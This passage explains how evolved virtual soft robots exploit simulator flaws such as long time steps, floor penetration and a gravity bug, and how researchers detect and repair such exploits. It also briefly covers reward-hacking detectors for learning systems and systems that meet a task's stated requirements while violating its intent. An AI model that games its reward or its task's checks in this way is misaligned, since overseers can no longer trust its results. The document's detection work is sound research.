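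For a single spring, semi-implicit Euler is stable only if the time step is shorter than 2/w, where w = √(k/m). The fastest vibration in a soft body sets the limit for the whole body, because the engine moves every cell with the same time step.

*Scalable sim-to-real transfer of soft robot designs* (2019) gives settings that can serve as an example. Its voxels are 1 centimetre wide and E is 10 million pascals, so a beam has a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre. If the material is as dense as water, each voxel weighs 1 gram, which gives

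w = √(100,000 / 0.001) = 10,000 radians per second

The time step must then be shorter than 2/10,000 seconds, or 0.2 milliseconds, so a ten-second trial takes more than 50,000 steps. If the material were 100 times as stiff, or 100 times as light, the limit would fall to 0.02 milliseconds.

Smaller cells also need shorter time steps. Halving the width of a body's cells makes each cell vibrate twice as fast, so the simulation needs twice as many steps. The body also has eight times as many cells, so a trial takes about 16 times as much computing.

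The time step limit is lower for a whole body than the 2/w for one beam, because an interior cell has six beams attached and can vibrate faster than it would on one. Damping lowers the limit further if the engine calculates the damping force from the old velocity. With *critical damping*, which is just enough to stop a spring from swinging back and forth, the limit for one beam falls from 2/w to about 0.83/w. Hiller and Lipson use a step of 1/(2πw), which leaves room for both effects. In the example, this step is 16 microseconds, so ten simulated seconds take about 630,000 steps.

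VoxCAD could update about 500,000 voxels per second on one processor core. At that speed, a ten-second trial of a 1,000-voxel body would take about 20 minutes to simulate, and a run of 30,000 trials would take more than a year. Softer materials, shorter trials and more processors shorten this, but researchers still have reason to give each body the longest time step that keeps its simulation stable.

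### The creatures that shrank to a few cells

Lehman and colleagues report what happened when the simulator in Cheney's soft-robot work tried to save time in this way. All four authors of *Unshackling Evolution* are also co-authors of the collection, so the story is first-hand. It went as follows:

1. The simulator estimated from the number of cells how short a step each body needed. Bodies with fewer cells got longer steps.
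2. During a long step, the lowest cells of a small body could move from above the floor to inside it before the engine detected a collision.
3. The engine pushed the cells out again with an upward force, which gave the creature energy that its muscles hadn't supplied.
4. The creature vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground, so it scored well.
5. Selection favoured such creatures, and bodies shrank to only a few cells.

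The network genotype may have made the shrinking easy. When a network describes several disconnected pieces, the program keeps only the most central one, so a single mutation that cuts off the centre can turn a large body into a tiny one.

Lehman and colleagues don't explain how an upward push became forward movement, but VoxCAD's friction rule may explain it. A resting cell stays in place until the sideways force on it exceeds a threshold, which rises with the cell's pressure on the floor. Once a cell bounces off the floor, it can move freely. A lopsided, vibrating body can therefore grip the floor during one part of each bounce and swing forward during another.

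The lengths of the time steps in these trials are unknown, but a simplified case shows why they matter. Suppose an undamped cell bounces on a contact spring as stiff as one of its own beams. With a time step of 1/(2πw), even a perfectly timed landing adds less than 1 per cent to the cell's energy. With a step five times as long, a landing can add about 10 per cent, and eight consecutive landings like this would more than double the energy. The longer step is still just within the stability limit for a single critically damped beam. A creature could therefore gain energy at the floor while its body stayed stable, and a check for exploding bodies would not detect the gain.

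Cheney's team made three changes. They increased the damping at ground contact, which removes energy as a cell lands but also makes genuine hopping harder. They raised the minimum size of a creature, which excluded the bodies with the longest time steps. They also changed how the time step was calculated so that cells sank less far into the ground. Only this last change addresses the cause, and it requires more computing for small bodies. Lehman and colleagues don't say how much each change contributed.

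*Unshackling Evolution* mentions neither the exploit nor the three changes. It refers readers to Hiller and Lipson for details of the simulator, but their published rule for the time step differs from the one in the anecdote. They calculate the step from the stiffness of each beam and the mass of the lighter voxel it joins, regardless of the number of cells, so three soft cells get the same step as 500 cells of the same material.

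Cheney's team may have used a different version of the program, or the anecdote may simplify what happened. The published rule allows a longer step when a body has no two stiff cells side by side, and a small body is less likely to contain such a pair. Small bodies could therefore have tended to get longer steps even though the program never counted their cells.

The part of the story about the floor fits the published simulator well. Hiller and Lipson made the floor only as stiff as the voxel touching it, so that contacts wouldn't require shorter time steps. They acknowledge that this allows "significant floor penetration in some cases". Their validation tests would not have revealed the problem, because they used a thin simulated beam that never touched a floor. The beam sagged by 0.822 millimetres, compared with 0.823 in theory, and its vibration frequencies were within 10 per cent of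 the theoretical values.

### Muscles that moved a creature by holding still

The small voxel bodies gained energy by vibrating. Lessin and Risi, in *Soft-Body Muscles for Evolved Virtual Creatures*, found creatures that moved by keeping their muscles clenched. Their skeletons were rigid, like those of Sims's creatures, but soft muscles pulled the parts together. The PhysX engine represented each muscle as a mesh of small pyramids and moved their corners to restore the muscle's shape.

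Lessin and Risi think small errors at the many corners added up to a net force, which pushed the creature along the ground. This way of moving was so easy to evolve that no genuine walkers appeared as long as fitness measured only locomotion.

To prevent it, they required every muscle to change its length by 25 per cent in each half-second of the trial. Few random creatures can do this, so they divided evolution into two stages. In the first stage, fitness measured only how well the muscles met the requirement. Once 5 per cent of the population met it fully, the program filled the population with copies of those creatures and began the second stage, which scored speed. In this stage, a creature whose muscles averaged 90 per cent of the requirement or less got a score of zero.

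Because the rule uses an average, a creature can fail a few checks and still pass. A creature with four muscles faces 48 checks in a six-second trial and can fail four of them completely while still averaging 92 per cent, so one muscle could stay clenched for two seconds. The published formula also needs correcting before anyone reuses it, because it takes the larger of 1 and the muscle's score, which lets every creature pass. According to the paper's explanation, it should take the smaller.

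Lessin and Risi made eight runs of about two weeks each, with 50 creatures per population. Of the four runs that achieved high fitness, one did so by exploiting a weakness in the fitness definition, and the other three produced real locomotion. One creature clawed its way forward by extending its two arms in turn. The fastest had a large sphere between two small ones, and moved like an inchworm by throwing the large sphere forward and then drawing it back more gently.

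### Surprising gaits that were real

Cheney and colleagues ran their experiment with no penalty and with three different ones: for the number of cells, for the number of muscle cells, and for the number of connections between cells. A creature that filled 400 of the 1,000 possible cells, for example, kept only 60 per cent of its distance under the first penalty. The bodies and gaits varied widely, but six types were common:

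| Gait | Body | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| L-Walker | a block shaped like an L | pivots at the bend as if on a hinge |
| Incher | a sharp spine, with the two muscle materials divided diagonally | arches its back to bring the hind leg forward, then flattens and reaches ahead |
| Push-Pull | often a large hind leg, a head and a thinner neck | pushes with the leg, then twists or tips its head to pull itself along |
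| Jitter | long, often mostly one muscle material | bounces its rear up and down |
| Jumper | upright, often mostly one muscle material | springs up and steers its fall forward |
| Wings | two arms that work like wings | brings its arms to the front, then pushes them down and out |

None of these requires an error in the physics, because muscle cells that swell and shrink against the floor can supply the energy. The Jitter may still exploit one, since it bounces along much as the tiny exploiters did. It also evolved only with a penalty, and a penalty on cells favours small bodies, as the exploit did. These similarities are only grounds for suspicion, and the visible pumping of its large rear is a good explanation that involves no error. Cheney and colleagues archived every evolved creature with the source code and settings, so anyone can check by rerunning a Jitter with shorter time steps.

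Some rarer creatures pulled themselves along with a kind of trunk, and others galloped on long legs stiffened by the bone-like material. In an environment with rings as obstacles, one evolved "teeth" that hooked onto the rings to help it across. The teeth were unplanned, but hooking onto rings would also work on a real course.

More materials allowed more gaits. With a single muscle material, creatures could do little except jump or bounce. Adding a soft passive material improved performance significantly, and then adding the second muscle material did so again. The stiff material made the gallop possible but had no significant effect on performance overall. Cheney and colleagues also asked several scientists to design fast robots by hand from the same materials. None of these designs beat the evolved ones, but Cheney and colleagues considered the sample too small to report as data.

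Later experiments tested voxel creatures in other environments, including narrow openings in Cheney, Bongard and Lipson's *Evolving Soft Robots in Tight Spaces* (2015). *Evolving soft locomotion in aquatic and terrestrial environments* (2017) added water to VoxCAD. The modified program calculates fluid forces on a surface mesh that is normally used only to draw the robot, then applies them to the voxels underneath. If the engine still calculates forces from the velocities of the previous time step, very light cells could gain speed from drag, as a thin fin can.

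### Evolution Gym and its safeguards

Early researchers mostly built their own simulators and tested one or two simple tasks, which made their algorithms hard to compare. *Evolution Gym* (Bhatia, Jackson and colleagues, 2022) introduced a common simulator with 32 tasks, including walking, climbing, carrying and throwing. Its robots are two-dimensional and made of square voxels with springs along their edges and diagonals. An outer algorithm proposes bodies, and an inner one trains a controller for each body before scoring it.

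The controller acts 50 times per simulated second, and the simulator takes 30 steps for each action, or 1,500 per second. Bhatia and colleagues chose these short steps for stability and added three other safeguards:

- *Strain limiting.* If a spring stretches or shrinks by more than 25 per cent, or 3 per cent in a rigid voxel, the simulator moves its ends to reduce the strain. Very strong muscle action can still exceed the limit.
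- *A folding penalty.* If a robot folds into itself, it loses 3 points and the trial restarts. The simulator detects folding when the number of colliding pairs of non-adjacent surface voxels exceeds the number of surface voxels.
- *Smoothed muscles.* A muscle moves only part of the way towards its target length at each step. Fast, abrupt commands therefore have little effect, and long, smooth movements work better, as they would with a real actuator.

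These measures make several known exploits harder but leave some gaps. A full square of 5 × 5 voxels has 16 on its surface, so it can have 16 colliding pairs without a penalty. Evolution Gym's simulator uses fourth-order Runge-Kutta, but it calculates contact forces only once per step and holds them constant until the next. MuJoCo's midpoint method for free bodies added energy when it held outside forces constant in this way. Evolution Gym's short steps should keep the error small, though it could still add up for a robot that touches the ground thousands of times.

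The valid solutions were often inventive. In the climbing task, a robot has to climb between two walls, and none of the bodies that Bhatia and colleagues designed by hand got very far. The best evolved climber had leg-like parts, a long flat back that increased its grip on the wall, and a hole through the middle of its body that helped it move. On a soft rope bridge, robots evolved a large front foot that increased contact and friction. Robots that had to lift a box out of a hole evolved something like a gripper on their underside.

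A hand-designed carrier performed almost as well as the best evolved one. Bhatia and colleagues tried three algorithms, and none solved the hardest tasks. The simplest, a genetic algorithm that used only mutation, did best overall.

### What researchers have used since

Evolution Gym is still in regular use. *Social Learning Strategies for Evolved Virtual Soft Robots* (2026) uses it to study robots that learn from one another, and *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* (2026) uses it to study how learning affects the evolution of bodies. *Generative Evolutionary Design of Voxel-Based Soft Robots with Provable Optimality* (2026) describes a limit of 5 × 5 voxels as standard practice. A grid of that size allows about 300 quadrillion arrangements of the five cell types, before excluding disconnected bodies and those without muscles. Researchers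 can test every body in a 3 × 3 grid for hidden exploits, but a 5 × 5 grid allows too many.

A shared simulator makes results comparable, but a single flaw in it can affect many studies, so some users add their own precautions. *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control* (2024) updates the controller's action only every fifth time step, to limit fast motions that might become unstable. At 50 control steps per second, a muscle can then reverse at most ten times per second, which allows five full cycles per second instead of 25.

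Another warning sign is a gait that works only under the exact conditions in which it evolved. *Robustness for Free* (2023) found that a standard optimisation algorithm produced soft-robot gaits that were not robust, while algorithms that search for many different good solutions could find gaits that tolerated significant changes in the environment. Fragility doesn't prove an exploit, because a fragile gait may still obey the simulated physics.

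Voxelyze is also still in use. *Designing morphologies of soft medical devices using cooperative neuro coevolution* (2025) uses it to evolve muscle-like actuators in a block of 20 × 8 × 8 voxels. The fixed dimensions leave evolution little opportunity to shrink the body to a few cells. Voxcraft, a later simulator based on Voxelyze, runs on graphics processors, which makes it practical to test many more robots, but each robot still has the same stability limit.

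Differentiable simulators can also speed up the search. They calculate how a small change in the design or controller would change the score, so an algorithm can improve a robot directly instead of trying random mutations. According to *A Unified Low-Dimensional Design Embedding for Joint Optimization* (2026), requiring a simulator to be differentiable strongly restricts which physical models, solvers and contact methods it can use. *Differentiable Simulation of Soft Robots with Frictional Contacts* (2025) notes that earlier differentiable simulators simplified their contact equations, and presents one that treats contact and friction more fully.

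Simulating contact more accurately matters here because the algorithm calculates which changes would improve the robot, and that calculation includes the simulator's errors. If pressing a foot deeper into the floor produces a larger free push, the algorithm will adjust the robot to press deeper, without needing a chance mutation. Researchers also still have to look at the results, as the soft robot that flew away at the University of Tsukuba in 2026 showed.

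## Telling an exploit from a real solution

In March 2026, a University of Tsukuba laboratory published the fitness graph for its flying soft robot. The graph looked just like one from a successful run. The lab found the exploit only because the supervisor knew the problem was tricky and asked for a video.

The laboratory's post calls the underlying mistake "Kaggle Science", meaning research so focused on raising one number that researchers overlook a bad result because its score is high. (Kaggle hosts online data-science competitions.) It adds that virtual robots are an easy case because people can look at them, which isn't possible in many other optimisation problems.

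Some exploits look ordinary even on video. A researcher can put a champion through a series of tests, roughly in order of increasing effort, and stop as soon as one reveals an exploit.

### Watch it move

Watching the evolved behavior takes a few minutes and catches exploits with visibly absurd results, such as flight or a motionless tower. It can also reveal unsuspected faults. Lehman and colleagues describe a simulated robot arm that took five times as long as before to evolve a reaching movement. Watching it showed that the arm slowly turned its elbow away from the target and then whipped it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round. It moved this way because a change to the simulator had disabled its main motor.

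A video can skip the physics step in which a simulation fails. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated robot that places a can in a basket and lets go. The can's speed then jumps from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in one 4-millisecond physics step. At 25 frames per second, a video shows only one step in ten, so the viewer sees the can fly but not what launched it. Drawing every step with the contacts marked solves this.

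Comparing the speed of the limbs with the speed of the body can also help. Miconi and Channon suggest this as a measure of efficiency, since limbs that move much faster than the creature are wasting effort. A creature that travels while its limbs barely move may be using an exploit. Lessin and Risi's creatures, for example, travelled with their muscles clenched, so their parts hardly moved relative to each other.

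Nobody can watch 30,000 trials, but software can help sort them. *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026) uses a vote among three video-interpreting AI models to judge whether a simulated animation shows what it should. For the trained animation generators, the vote agreed with human judges 87 to 89 per cent of the time. Such a vote can choose which videos a person watches first, but with about one error in eight, it shouldn't decide which creatures' solutions are genuine.

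### Look for sudden jumps in fitness

Checking for suspiciously good scores takes almost no effort, because the program already stores them. Krcah's somersaulting creatures scored nearly ten times better than the jumpers before them. Lehman and colleagues also describe software, evolved to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, that became almost perfect suspiciously early. It used forces so large that the stored number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded a force of zero.

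In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), Shihab, Akter and Sharma automate this kind of check for systems that learn by trial and error. One of their six detectors flags any score more than three interquartile ranges above the upper quartile. If the middle half of a population travels between 2 and 3 metres, the detector flags any distance over 6 metres. On episodes labelled by experts, the six detectors together found 81.7 per cent of the real cases of reward hacking, and 78.4 per cent of what they flagged was real. In an evolving population, the rule has to use quartiles from earlier generations, because an exploit's scores no longer stand out once it has spread to most of the population.

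A jump is weak evidence either way. Miconi and Channon's successful runs also began flat and then rose quickly when the first repeating movement appeared, and the Tsukuba graph had no suspicious jump. Even a score that looks impossible can be genuine. One evolved program in Lehman and colleagues' collection seemed to have too few rules to do its job, so the experimenters tested it on every possible input, expecting to find a bug. It passed every case because it used the order in which the system evaluated rules.

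### Account for the energy

A better comparison is with what the creature's own muscles could have achieved. In an ordinary trial on a fixed floor, only the muscles can add energy. Friction, damping and collisions take it away. Between any two moments, therefore,

energy at the end − energy at the start ≤ work done by the muscles

Energy here includes the energy of all the parts' motion and height, plus the energy stored in the joint springs. If the left side is larger, the extra energy came from the simulator.

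The program calculates the muscles' work by multiplying each joint's torque by its turning speed and the time step, then adding up the results. It should use the average of the speeds before and after the step. For example, if a force of 10 newtons pushes a 1-kilogram part from rest for 0.01 seconds, the part reaches 0.1 metres per second and gains 0.005 joules of kinetic energy. The average speed gives exactly that amount of work, while the speed before the step gives zero and the speed after it gives 0.01 joules, twice the correct amount.

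A hypothetical one-legged hopper weighs 2 kilograms and starts at rest. Its knee muscle exerts 5 newton-metres while the joint opens at 7 radians per second, so the muscle does 0.35 joules of work per 0.01-second step, or 3.5 joules over ten steps. At the top of the hop, the centre of mass is 45 centimetres higher than at the start.

| Entry | Joules |
|---|---|
| Height gained (2 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.45 m) | +8.8 |
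| Motion of all parts at the top | +1.0 |
| Change in energy stored in joint springs | −0.3 |
| **Total gain** | **9.5** |
| Work done by the muscle | 3.5 |
| **Supplied by the simulator, at least** | **6.0** |

The muscle and springs could have lifted the hopper by at most 19 centimetres. The simulator added at least 6 joules, because friction and damping must also have removed some energy. Repeating the calculation for each step shows where the energy entered. Suppose the hopper's energy rises by 6.4 joules in one step while the muscle does 0.3 joules of work, and the log records the knee pressed against its stop. The simulator then added 6.1 joules at the joint limit, and the hopper lost 0.1 joules in other steps.

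An energy gain that remains after the bodies separate is much stronger evidence of an exploit than a brief spike. *Energy-Controllable Time Integration for Elastodynamic Contact* (2026) reports short spikes during collisions even with an integrator that otherwise keeps energy nearly constant, so a spike alone is not enough to show that a creature is exploiting the simulation.

Energy totals for a whole trial can hide energy that the simulator wrongly added. A crawler that starts and ends at rest at the same height has gained no energy, so it passes the inequality even if its muscles supplied 38 joules, the simulator added 12, and friction removed all 50. To catch this, the program must also add up the losses. *Review of contact models used in Discrete Element Method (DEM)* (2025), which covers simulations of colliding grains, describes a similar oversight in one contact model, where the energy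 associated with slipping ended about 3 per cent too high. The review suggests that this went largely unnoticed because most simulated grains lose energy when they collide, which masked the gain.

Energy accounting also doesn't detect a falling tower, because the tower uses energy it really had at the start. It misses impossibly strong muscles, because their work looks legitimate, and unrealistic grip, because friction does no work on a foot that doesn't slide.

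Another check doesn't require measuring forces. While a creature is in the air and air resistance is switched off, its centre of mass must accelerate downwards at 9.81 metres per second squared, however it moves its limbs. *PhysCodeBench* (2026) applies this check to simulated falling objects and allows an error of 5 per cent. It would catch a robot that kept climbing with nothing touching it, but not one that a single bad contact had thrown upwards, because that robot would then follow a normal path.

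Researchers can also test the physics engine before evolving anything. *GAUGE* (2026) compares a simulated pendulum's energy at the peaks of its swing, where all of it is potential energy, and gives a negative value if the energy has grown. A good result shows that the engine handles the pendulum's energy correctly, but not that it will do so for every body evolution might build.

Most of the effort in keeping an energy account goes into programming it, but the computing time also adds up. Zhou and colleagues' recorder, which logs motion and contacts, adds 7.5 to 11.6 milliseconds of computing to each 4-millisecond step. This adds less than half a minute to a ten-second trial, but six and a half to ten days to 30,000 trials run one after another. It therefore makes sense to record only the champions and a sample of the other creatures.

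### Halve the time step

Repeating a trial with half the time step only doubles the computing. If the score depends on an integration or contact error, it will usually change, and a large change in either direction is suspicious. Explicit Euler's integration error shrinks with shorter steps, but a correction that removes an overlap in a single step pushes the objects apart faster. The basket and the can overlapped by a median of 21.5 millimetres, according to the engine. Removing that overlap takes a speed of 5.4 metres per second in a 4-millisecond step, and would take 10.8 metres per second in a 2-millisecond step.

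The controller has to keep its original timing when the physics step changes. If its oscillators advance once per step, halving the step makes them run twice as fast in simulated time, and even a walker that doesn't exploit the simulator may fall over.

Chaos can cause false alarms too. If a difference of a thousandth of a millimetre doubles every tenth of a second, it reaches a metre in two seconds. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026) encountered this problem in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* when they compared releases of a simulated double pendulum. Comparing average scores over many slightly different starts is therefore safer than comparing two individual paths.

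Zhou and colleagues avoid most of the problem by replaying the recorded motor commands exactly and changing one setting 0.1 seconds before the suspicious event, so the runs are identical until that change. They always replay from the beginning because their physics engine, PhysX, cannot restore a saved state exactly once bodies touch.

Halving the time step doesn't expose fitness loopholes, or simulation faults that don't depend on the step's length. The can's reported overlap, for example, was false. PhysX's distance calculation used a fixed threshold that gave wrong results for small pieces of the basket's thin wall, so it registered contact between surfaces typically 15 millimetres apart, and it would do so at any time step.

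### Run it for longer and disturb the start

A longer trial exposes a champion that fell over or pushed off once and then stopped. As Taylor and Massey warned, it can't guarantee that the behaviour will continue, but a graph of distance against time shows whether the creature has already stopped. A trial ten times longer takes ten times the computing, which is practical for a single champion.

This test does not detect a fluttering fin that gains energy at every time step. It can also wrongly count against a real solution. If the original trials lasted ten seconds, selection never rewarded balance after that, so a creature that trips at twelve seconds may just be a mediocre walker.

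Slightly changing the starting conditions exposes behaviour that depends on an accidental alignment. The researcher might run a hundred trials, raising the creature by a millimetre, tilting it by a degree, or delaying its controller by half a time step. If the creature travels 8 metres from the original start but only 1 metre from almost all the others, the longer distance depended on that start. A hundred trials take less computation than evaluating one generation of 300 creatures.

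Researchers should check the starting state for overlapping parts. In LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, Zhou and colleagues found objects partly inside the floor or table in 650 of 2,000 stored starting states. The physics simulator, MuJoCo, pushed them out at up to 1.83 metres per second. The objects came to rest before the robot acted, so the scores barely changed, but a program that scored movement from the first step would have counted this motion.

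A robust exploit can pass this test, and a real gait with poor balance may fail it. A creature that glides by clenching its muscles, for example, will probably do so from any starting position.

### Try a second physics engine

Two engines rarely have the same bug. Zhou and colleagues placed the can at 300 resting positions in its basket, without a robot. The can flew out from 91 per cent of these positions in PhysX, with the benchmark's settings, and from 5 per cent in MuJoCo. An engine's settings also affect the result. A third engine, Bullet, pushed the can out of a 20-millimetre overlap at about 1 metre per second by default, but at ten times that speed with stronger error correction.

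Robotics teams already use this test routinely. *Booster Lab* (2026) replays walking controllers for a humanoid robot in MuJoCo and then in another simulator, Webots, before trying them on hardware. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) trained controllers in neural networks that had learned to imitate a robot's motion from recordings. At most 0.2 per cent of 512 episodes in those networks ended in a fall, but the same controllers fell in all 80 episodes in a physics engine. The recordings contained no falls, so the networks had not learned to simulate one.

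Failure in the second engine does not always mean that the champion exploited the first. According to *SKooP* (2026), Isaac Gym sets a motor's rotor inertia to zero by default, and the same setting in MuJoCo makes the robot fail. An experimenter who copied the model without noticing this could reject a sound gait. Success in the second engine isn't conclusive either, because both engines may idealise motors in the same way, and a loophole in the fitness measure works in any engine.

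This test usually takes the most work because someone has to rebuild the body, joints, muscles and contacts. That can take days, even though the trial takes seconds.

### Detectors that work without a viewer

Zhou and colleagues' program, SimuGuard, combines several of these tests. It looks for an object that has recently touched something, is moving faster than 0.5 metres per second, and has changed its velocity by at least 0.35 metres per second in one step. The object must then travel at least 4 centimetres. SimuGuard ignores the event if gravity could explain it. An object that drops 20 centimetres reaches about 2 metres per second, so only a speed above about 3 metres per second would count. It also ignores objects that a moving robot carries along, such as bread in a basket the robot has shoved.

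On the can task, five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged clips physically implausible, but on two other benchmarks only 26 and 30 per cent of the flags they checked were correct. The detector compares speeds and doesn't calculate the work done on the object, so Zhou and colleagues leave the final decision to people. An energy calculation gives clearer evidence of an exploit in the can task, where the 10-gram can gained 2.4 joules while no part of the robot was touching it.

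When researchers corrected the threshold in PhysX, one robot controller succeeded in 98 of 100 new trials on five container tasks, up from 89. These errors mostly hurt the robots' performance, but evolution would favour the same kind of error if it threw an object in a rewarded direction. SimuGuard would need changes to work for walking creatures, because it treats motion caused by the robot's own contact as legitimate, and a creature's exploit often starts with contact from its own foot.

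Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael check the simulator for faults rather than looking for suspicious trials. They list relations that correct physics must satisfy, such as a fixed distance between two joints or constant energy in an undamped pendulum, and measure which ones a simulator breaks. When the measurements contained no noise, they traced all 15 faults they had planted to the relations those faults violated, with no false alarms. A programmer can use the broken relation to work out where to look, which isn't possible from a falling score alone. But someone must first know the correct relations, and these differ from body to body in an evolving population.

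### Hard cases

Lehman and colleagues describe how Antoine Cully's team evolved a large collection of gaits for a six-legged robot, to prepare it for damage. The program searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how long each foot touched the ground. The team thought the robot couldn't walk without any of its feet touching the ground, but evolution produced a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

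Nothing in the description suggests an error in the physics, and a real robot with elbows could plausibly do the same. The score does depend on a technicality, since the program ignored the first few tenths of a second, when the robot was still turning over. But it ignored them in order to measure the steady gait, which did keep the robot's feet off the ground. Cully's team wanted unusual ways to walk, so this gait was a success, though it would be a loophole if the robot had to carry a camera on its back.

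The "acrobat" from Chaumont and colleagues' experiment with virtual catapults is harder to judge. The experiment scored throws by how far the block landed from the thrower's centre of mass. The acrobat starts upside down, apparently standing on the block. It jerks violently into a whole-body somersault and releases the block when the acrobat is upright and the block is at its highest point. The body then falls forwards while the block flies off.

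The thrower falls in the direction of the throw, which if anything reduces its measured distance, so it doesn't appear to be scoring by moving away from its block. It may get some energy from starting tall, but using its own falling weight is a legitimate way to throw. The jerk is more suspicious because it happens while the creature presses against the block and the floor, where a faulty contact could add energy. Chaumont and colleagues note that athletic footballers use a similar somersault to make longer throw-ins, so the movement works in reality, but the simulated throw could still have gained speed from a physics error. Tracking the energy from the start to the moment of release, and checking that the floor's grip was realistic, would settle most of these doubts.

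A creature might bounce along quickly when the coefficient of friction is exactly 0.80 but tumble at 0.78 or 0.82. This fragility alone doesn't show whether the gait exploits the physics engine or is a real but finely tuned motion. The experimenter can test the creature at many friction values, then repeat the tests with half the time step. If the best friction value moves to, say, 0.74, the gait depends on how the engine computes contacts. If it stays at 0.80, the gait is probably a real motion that requires the foot to stop slipping at just the right moment.

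Lehman and colleagues describe a physical counterpart, an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved without a simulator, so it certainly obeyed physics. The circuit told two signals apart perfectly, but only on the particular chip used and at the laboratory's temperature. The bouncer would be a fitness loophole if the experimenter wanted a robot for ordinary floors, because the trial tested only one floor. For someone studying what is possible on that surface, it would be a legitimate result.

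### A fact about the physics or about the experimenter?

An attempt to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, also in Lehman and colleagues' collection, shows the case for judging by physics most clearly. Evolution placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and the programmers asked why the physicists' model had allowed it. They disagreed about who was to blame, but agreed that real atoms can't do this. The hopper's missing 6 joules are likewise a physical fact that doesn't depend on whether the experimenter likes the result.

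The case for using intention to identify exploits rests on results that break no physical law. The same collection includes an evolved lens system that met every formal requirement and beat earlier designs by a factor of two, but had one lens more than 20 metres thick. Light would pass through the system as calculated, and it failed only because people wanted something they could build. Hayles makes this point about Sims, whose intentions were implicit in his fitness measures and became explicit when he stepped in to prevent "inelegant" results. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to Lehman and colleagues' collection, likewise describes systems that meet a task's stated requirements but violate its intent.

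A purely physical definition of an exploit needs a tolerance, because every simulation contains some error and every creature would otherwise count as an exploiter. The right tolerance depends on the purpose. A definition based on intention is also hard to apply, because people may discover what they wanted only when they see the result, and they may be more forgiving when the score is flattering. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a partial remedy for learning systems by comparing the optimised behaviour with a reference behaviour. If the optimised behaviour scores higher but serves the real goal less well, the system has exploited the measure. The experimenter still has to say what the real goal is, preferably before the run.

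For simulator exploits, the most useful evidence is how far the creature travels after someone corrects the error. A creature that then covers only 10 per cent of its original distance depended on the error, while one that still covers 97 per cent did not, even if its energy figures don't balance. The experimenter's opinion doesn't change this measurement, but the experimenter still decides whether to reject the creature.

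## Closing a loophole without stopping evolution

Deleting a cheating champion achieves little, because its relatives share the trick and one of them will be the next champion. The experimenter has to change the experiment, preferably without making it harder for creatures that really walk to evolve.

Doncieux (2014) distinguishes two kinds of change. A *goal refiner* adds a requirement, so a different creature may become the best one. A *process helper* makes the search more efficient without changing which creature is best. *Beyond black-box optimization*, a review by Doncieux and Mouret, sorts the field's literature the same way. If a falling tower has the highest possible score, a process helper can't fix that, and the search may even find the tower sooner. But if a good walker would outscore the tower, a process helper can give walkers time to evolve.

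### What each repair costs

| Repair | What speaks for it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the physics | Removes the error for every body and every score | Someone has to find the error, and accurate physics often runs slower |
| Restrict the bodies | Quick to program and needs almost no computing | Excludes good designs too |
| Change the starting state | Removes energy that the muscles didn't supply | Lengthens every trial and misses creatures that wait before falling |
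| Change the score | Works on loopholes that obey the physics | The new score may have a loophole of its own |
| Discard offenders | Works before anyone understands the cause | Misses small cheats and may remove the ancestors of good creatures |
| Vary conditions between trials | Stops creatures from relying on one exact setting | Needs more trials or makes scores noisier |
| Change how selection works | Keeps slow beginners in the population | Usually leaves the exploit as rewarding as before |

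Many experiments need several of these repairs at once. Cheney's team, for example, both raised the minimum body size and corrected the time step. *Improving Evolvability of Morphologies and Controllers of Developmental Soft-Bodied Robots* (2015) evolves two-dimensional soft bodies that grow from a single dividing cell, and it combines three repairs. A body that reaches 256 cells while growing gets a fitness of zero, which rules out uncontrolled growth. If growth creates more than 1,024 cells in total, the program multiplies the fitness by 0.1 to discourage bodies that keep making and destroying cells. Gravity is off during growth, so a finished body sags when the program turns it on. The muscles therefore stay off until every part has stayed below a set speed for 800 time steps.

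If every offender gets zero fitness and most of the first generation offends, the program has few differences in score to select on. With the milder penalty, which cuts fitness tenfold, an offender that travels 8 metres scores 0.8 and still outranks a permitted body that travels half a metre, so its descendants have a chance to lose the fault and keep the gait. The milder penalty fails when the exploit raises the score too much. Krcah's somersaulting creatures scored nearly ten times better than the jumpers, so a tenfold cut would only just have cancelled their advantage.

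### From a falling stick to a walker

Around 1999, the programmer Lawrence Kesteloot evolved two-dimensional robots made of point masses and springs, modelled on an online game called Soda Constructor. Some springs acted as muscles, contracting rhythmically. Kesteloot's account, *Genetic Robots* (2006), describes each repair and the robot that evolved after it.

The goal was a robot with several muscles that worked together to pull it along the ground. The first score measured how well a robot got from one side of a room to the other, and evolution produced a tall stick that fell over. Kesteloot then scored how quickly a robot touched one wall and then the other. This produced a very wide robot that collapsed, touching the right wall and then the left.

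Because creatures kept using the walls to cheat, Kesteloot removed the walls and scored the distance covered in a fixed time. A pogo stick soon evolved. It seemed to need one exact strength of gravity to bounce properly, so Kesteloot varied gravity from generation to generation, but the pogo stick survived this and several other changes.

The pogo stick was relying on a bug. Kesteloot had left mass out of the calculation of gravity, so the same force F pulled on every point, and heavy points fell too slowly. The stick had evolved a top end much heavier than its foot. When a stick of length L with a mass m at the top tips over around its foot, a small lean should grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) every √(L/g) seconds, where g is the acceleration of gravity, whatever the mass. With the bug, the same growth takes √(mL/F) seconds, so making the top 100 times as heavy makes the stick take ten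 times as long to topple. This works at any strength of gravity, which would explain why varying gravity didn't help.

After Kesteloot fixed the bug, a leaning triangle evolved, and no working pogo stick appeared again. The triangle moved, but it couldn't reverse, or stop and continue. Kesteloot admitted that the score had never rewarded this. The next version brought back the walls and reversed a robot's muscle timing whenever it touched a wall, so that it could head back. The pogo stick returned, but without the bug it was unstable. It evolved to start as far to the right as possible and fall flat to the left.

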